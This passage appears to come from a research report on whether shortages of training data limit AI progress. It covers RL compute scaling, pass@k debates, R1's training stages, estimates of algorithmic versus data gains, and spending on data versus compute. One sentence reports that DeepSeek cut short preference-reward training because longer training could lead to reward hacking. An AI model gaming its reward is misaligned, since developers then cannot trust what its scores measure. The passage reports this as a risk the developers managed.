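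R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C₀ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value in one of their fits, twice C₀ gives 80% of the gain, four times C₀ gives 94%, and ten times C₀ gives 99%.

The group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters. They then continued training to 100,000 chip-hours, and the measured pass rates closely followed the forecast. The fitted ceiling for their method was a pass rate of 0.61 on held-out maths problems.

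This ceiling varies with the training method and the model. In an earlier version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues increased compute by making more passes over about 53,000 maths problems, of which they set aside 1,000 for testing. Repeating a problem is more useful than repeating a page of text, because the model makes new attempts each time and those attempts get new labels. Still, they got better results when they permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. They did not test how the ceiling depends on the number or variety of problems, so the curve does not show how much a developer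 would gain from buying more problems.

Early reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Developers could increase that about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. They have already made some of this increase. OpenAI raised reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models.

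Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive a similar S-shaped curve from theory, along with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both are approximations over a limited range. They also used fitted curves to predict performance later in training. The accuracy of these predictions varied with the training tasks and the subject of the test, so a forecast that works for maths may fail for other tasks.

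### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model's pass rate can rise because the model has learned to solve new problems, or only because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish the two, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

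Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, training raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 steadily fell.

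For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 61%, because the trained model rarely solves the harder problem.

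Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains the reasoning that reinforcement learning appears to teach. On AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. The probability comparison covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k results. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain those results. The group read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest solvable problems in one test and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

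By contrast, distillation from R1's solutions produced a model that solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A stronger teacher can therefore supply methods that the student lacks.

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. Between epochs 5 and 20 of their run, average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but more problems went from solved to unsolved.

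Chance could explain some of the new solutions. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and may succeed in the next 256 without any training. A more convincing experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO could not learn from a group of attempts that all failed, but this set-up gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so training can make the failed approaches less likely.

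Even ordinary GRPO can increase the number of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues found that this number usually shrank in maths, but that training on maths increased it on a planning task called BoxNet. The trained model solved 9.9% of the BoxNet problems with one attempt, up from 3.8%, and 51.0% with 1,024 attempts, up from 34.0%. On a separate set of 240 questions, the trained model used fewer methods per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

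Those methods may not be new. If the base model uses a method in 2% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers has a 72% chance of not including it. The group's own theory explains the results by assuming that training only changes how often the model chooses each existing method. Similarly, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

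New abilities are harder to distinguish from more reliable ones in long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements multiply over many steps. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The model can now solve a problem it practically couldn't before, though it has learned no new kind of step.

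*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes the debate over whether reinforcement learning can build new abilities as unresolved, and suggests that they are most likely to appear at the edge of what the base model can do. If reinforcement learning can build new abilities, checked tasks could replace more of the missing text. Otherwise, it can only make existing abilities more reliable, and its gains will eventually depend on what pretraining provides. Greater reliability is still valuable to a user who wants one correct answer.

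Losing rare solutions may still be a drawback. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that a developer with a good checker can use a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, by generating many answers and keeping the right one. The paper recommends protecting these rare successes during training, as a goal separate from raising the average score.

### Work that no program can check

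Most writing, advice and planning tasks have no answer key, so the value of checked tasks also depends on whether training on them improves performance on tasks that can't be checked this way. Guo and colleagues report R1's scores after each stage of training, which lets readers separate the effects of checked tasks from those of other labels.

| Model and latest training stage | AIME 2024 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred replies) |
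|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, checked tasks only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, first demonstrations | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, checked tasks | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, more demonstrations | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, checked tasks and reward models | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The stage that used checked tasks alone raised R1's maths score by 15 points but barely changed how well it followed instructions. The share of its replies that were preferred rose most in the last stage, by 25.5 points, when the team added reward models. The team had trained one of these on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3. They used preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

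The same tasks can affect models differently. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped the Qwen model with programming, but not in every other area. By contrast, the programming tasks that the model in *Absolute Zero* invented for itself led to large gains in maths, though maths answers are also easy to check.

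Developers can extend the method by turning more office work into tasks with a checkable result. Barber and Denain describe growing demand for tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. A grader can compare a spreadsheet with a reference copy, but such checks miss aspects of many tasks. One researcher observed that several programs may pass the same tests even though some are better designed. Rubrics can cover some of these differences, but they bring the risks of using a model as judge. When training R1, DeepSeek had people annotate demonstrations for tasks that lacked a reliable signal, and limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to a few hundred steps.

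## How far better data has carried progress

Experiments show that filtering, rewriting and automatic checks improve models, but not how much of the progress of recent years came from data, because datasets, model designs and compute all improved at the same time. To separate their effects, researchers train older and newer kinds of model on the same text, or the same kind of model on older and newer text, and work out how much compute each change saves. A change that lets a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute has a tenfold compute-equivalent gain.

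### Old models on new data

In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers combined seven public model recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the model's design and training settings. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a crawl of the web. The researchers looked for the best model size for each combination and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

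With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, the change in data gave a 12-fold gain and the change in recipe a 3.7-fold gain. These gains multiply, so it is fairer to compare them in doublings. Data gave 3.6 doublings and the recipe gave 1.9, so data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

That share is uncertain because the gains from data and the recipe overlap. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold we get by multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold for data and 3.7-fold for the recipe. The credit therefore depends on which we count first. If we count data first, data account for 12-fold and the recipe adds another 1.25-fold, but if we count the recipe first, it accounts for 3.7-fold and data add another fourfold. Data's share of the doublings could be anywhere from 52% to 92%, assuming that the researchers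 measured both separate gains from the 2019 starting point.

The researchers warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of that work kept very large training runs stable or made them fit into memory. Neither benefit shows up in a run with about a five-millionth of the estimated compute for Llama 4 Behemoth. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, as Mohri and colleagues found with unfiltered web pages.

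The experiment is also limited as evidence about scarcity, because no model needed more text than its dataset contained. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train on about 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The 12-fold gain therefore comes from choosing better text, not from having more of it.

Strict filtering can save a developer a great deal of compute but make new text run out sooner. The best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a 12-fold saving in compute lets a model reach the same score with about 3.5 times less text. But the FineWeb-Edu classifier discards 91% of the text it receives, which cuts the supply 11-fold. By this rough measure, filtering reduces the supply of text more than it reduces the amount needed.

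### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the progress to a change in model design. They compared LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, while in a Transformer each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters.

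The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased, so their advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The group extrapolated the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for a notable 2023 model, and combined the result with estimates for other changes since 2012.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
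| Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The table leaves out data selection because the researchers did not test it. They estimate from other work that it gives up to a threefold gain, but considered that estimate too uncertain to include. If it were included, data would account for at most 12% of the doublings, compared with two thirds in the 2026 experiment.

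Most of this disagreement arises because the two studies cover different improvements. The 2026 experiment excludes the largest row in the table because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. It also excludes the second row because it used the best model size for every combination. The remaining model improvements are worth 2.6-fold in one study and 3.7-fold in the other, which is fairly close given that the two lists of improvements differ.

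The estimates for data are further apart, at threefold and 12-fold, but they cover different years. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, before the most successful public filters came out. They note that most older web datasets were within threefold of each other, while Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline, which appeared in 2024.

The gain in the second row of the table is also partly due to data. Following the Chinchilla law meant training smaller models on much more text, which developers could do only because they had the text. If they run out, they will have to move back towards larger models and fewer new tokens per parameter, and will lose some of the gain.

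The 352-fold figure requires a long extrapolation. According to a February 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the point where the group estimates the gain. The review also quotes an earlier total from the same project, over 20,000-fold at 10²³ operations. A small error in the slope of either curve greatly changes such totals.

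*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated progress from the published results of hundreds of models, found instead that changes in the slopes, or scaling exponents, had contributed very little. But newer models also tended to be larger, so historical results make it hard to tell a better algorithm from one that merely works better at scale.

If gains do depend on scale, steady improvement may involve no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. These models use only part of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

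*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms worked best at large scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed them because compute was growing, and might have found different ones with less compute. The same could be true of text. While new text was plentiful, researchers had little reason to look for methods that need less of it, so past progress may understate how well they could cope with a shortage.

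### Why loss and benchmarks give different shares

How much progress is credited to better data also depends on how progress is measured. A model is best at predicting the kind of text it trained on, and Gundlach and colleagues give this as a reason datasets are hard to compare by loss. Researchers who measure loss therefore usually keep the dataset the same, so every gain they find comes from the model or its training method.

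Researchers can use benchmarks to compare datasets, but benchmarks favour text that resembles their questions. Training on FineWeb-Edu, for instance, greatly improved models' scores on school science questions but increased their loss on Reddit threads.

Similarly, in the 2026 experiment, The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including scientific papers, program code, court opinions and patents, and it probably did worse because the ten benchmarks test little of what models learn from those sources. Programming tests might have reversed the ranking and changed the share of progress credited to data.

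### Progress that neither study explains

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a gain of about threefold a year, which would compound to more than 700-fold over six years. The 2026 experiment found a 15-fold gain, which is 3.9 of the 9.5 doublings in that larger figure, or about two fifths. Data's two-thirds share applies only to those two fifths. The other three fifths must come from larger scale or from methods the experiment left out, unless the threefold estimate is too high.

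The estimate of progress in the review for Epoch AI is higher still, at around tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs do not differ enough to plausibly explain a gain that large, so something other than design must account for much of it.

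One candidate is purpose-made data. The review credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best version of this argument. He points out that developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often model-written text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. He adds that they pay a great deal for it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for instance, have nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but do far better on benchmarks. However, Alibaba also trained them on far more text, so this comparison does not separate better data from more data.

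Distillation could explain some very large gains. The review's example is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and the developer of the best model has no better model to distill from. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

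The review's author concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but doubts that either fully accounts for the numbers. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale to work.

### Has capability growth slowed?

If a shortage of data were already holding developers back, models should be improving more slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, is one way to check this. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single score has no meaning by itself, but a change in how fast scores rise indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

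Epoch AI calculated from data of 1 September 2026 that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Among models without this training, the best score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The table lists some of the record-setting models.

| Released | Model | ECI |
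|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record on Epoch AI's index rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, and by 7.4 points in the six months after that. No model in the July and August 2026 data beat Claude Fable 5, but two months is too short a period to establish a slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model, so newer scores may not be directly comparable with these. Two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index that month.

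These numbers are evidence against the claim that AI had already run out of useful data by the end of 2024. They are much weaker evidence about the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, whose median date for full use of public text is 2028. If that forecast is right, there was no reason to expect a slowdown by the end of 2024.

Nor does a steady trend reveal what is causing it. Suppose that

yearly rise in ECI = contribution of compute + contribution of data

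A 14-point rise could be 10 points from compute and 4 from data, or the reverse. As long as developers increase both every year, we can't tell which from the total alone. To separate the two effects, we need a case in which one changed and the other barely did.

DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month later. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a difference of nearly half a year's progress at the recent rate. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the experimental version, used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. Checked tasks, demonstrations and reward models therefore improved the model a lot without new web text or a much larger training run. But R1 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so part of the gain comes from using more compute for every question.

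Some of the rise may also come from training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models. This matters more for data than for other causes of progress, because a developer trying to raise a benchmark score would buy or generate training tasks that imitate the benchmark. When Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

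### Spending on data and on compute

Budgets offer another test. If data held a developer back more than compute did, we would expect it to spend more and more of its money on data. The Chinchilla law shows how scarce text would have to be before data became the larger expense. Suppose every new token has a price, as every operation does. A developer with a fixed budget then gets the lowest loss when

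(β × B/D^β) / (α × A/N^α) = 1 + (spending on data / spending on compute)

When text is free, the right side is 1 and the equation gives the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. When the developer spends as much on data as on compute, the right side is 2, and the developer accepts a much larger loss from limited text. With the refitted constants, the equation then holds at about three tokens per parameter instead of 20.

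Developers who overtrain use far more text than that. Llama 3-70B, for example, was trained on 214 tokens per parameter. Developers could not afford to do this if web text cost them nearly as much as compute, which suggests that text was not expensive, at least for pretraining the models with published figures.

Most spending on data goes to experts, labels and tasks for post-training, which this formula does not cover. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments. According to the review for Epoch AI, both Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions on data-related costs, including environments, and Surge AI, which sells human labels, had revenue of over $1 billion.

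Compute costs much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It spent $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

A budget of $1 billion for environments is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic was projected to spend on training compute in 2025, out of total costs of $9.7 billion, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. The same budget is only 2.5% of Anthropic's $40 billion, but that comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $40 billion includes compute used to answer customers' requests and the discussion about environments dates from a time when the company was much smaller.

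The gap narrows further for the tasks themselves. At $2,000 each, $1 billion buys 500,000 tasks. Mechanize estimates that training uses $2,400 of compute per task, or $1.2 billion in total, so the data costs almost as much as the compute. At $200 each, the same money buys 5 million tasks, and the compute costs $12 billion. Data could therefore become the larger expense in reinforcement learning before it does elsewhere, if developers need more of the complex software tasks that cost up to $20,000.

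Across a whole company, spending on data is a long way from matching spending on compute. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Starting from $1 billion, against $40 billion for compute, data spending would have to grow eightfold a year to catch up within five to six years.

However, much of what developers spend on data can appear under other headings in their accounts. The pay of engineers who design filters or write graders appears under salaries. A developer that has a model rewrite web pages, label answers or attempt the same task 16 times is spending on data through compute, and most methods that replace human text and labels work this way. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was larger than the environment budget it had discussed, but a company might record such a settlement as a legal cost. Some valuable data, such as customers' corrections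 of a model's answers, may cost a developer almost nothing.

Developers may also spend little on data because what they need is not for sale. A developer could not, at any price, train on most private messages or double the number of specialists who can judge an answer in a narrow field. Prices would be a better sign of scarcity than total budgets. If developers had to pay more each year for the same work, such as an hour of a specialist's time or a task of a given difficulty, supply would be falling behind demand, even if they still spent more on compute than on data.
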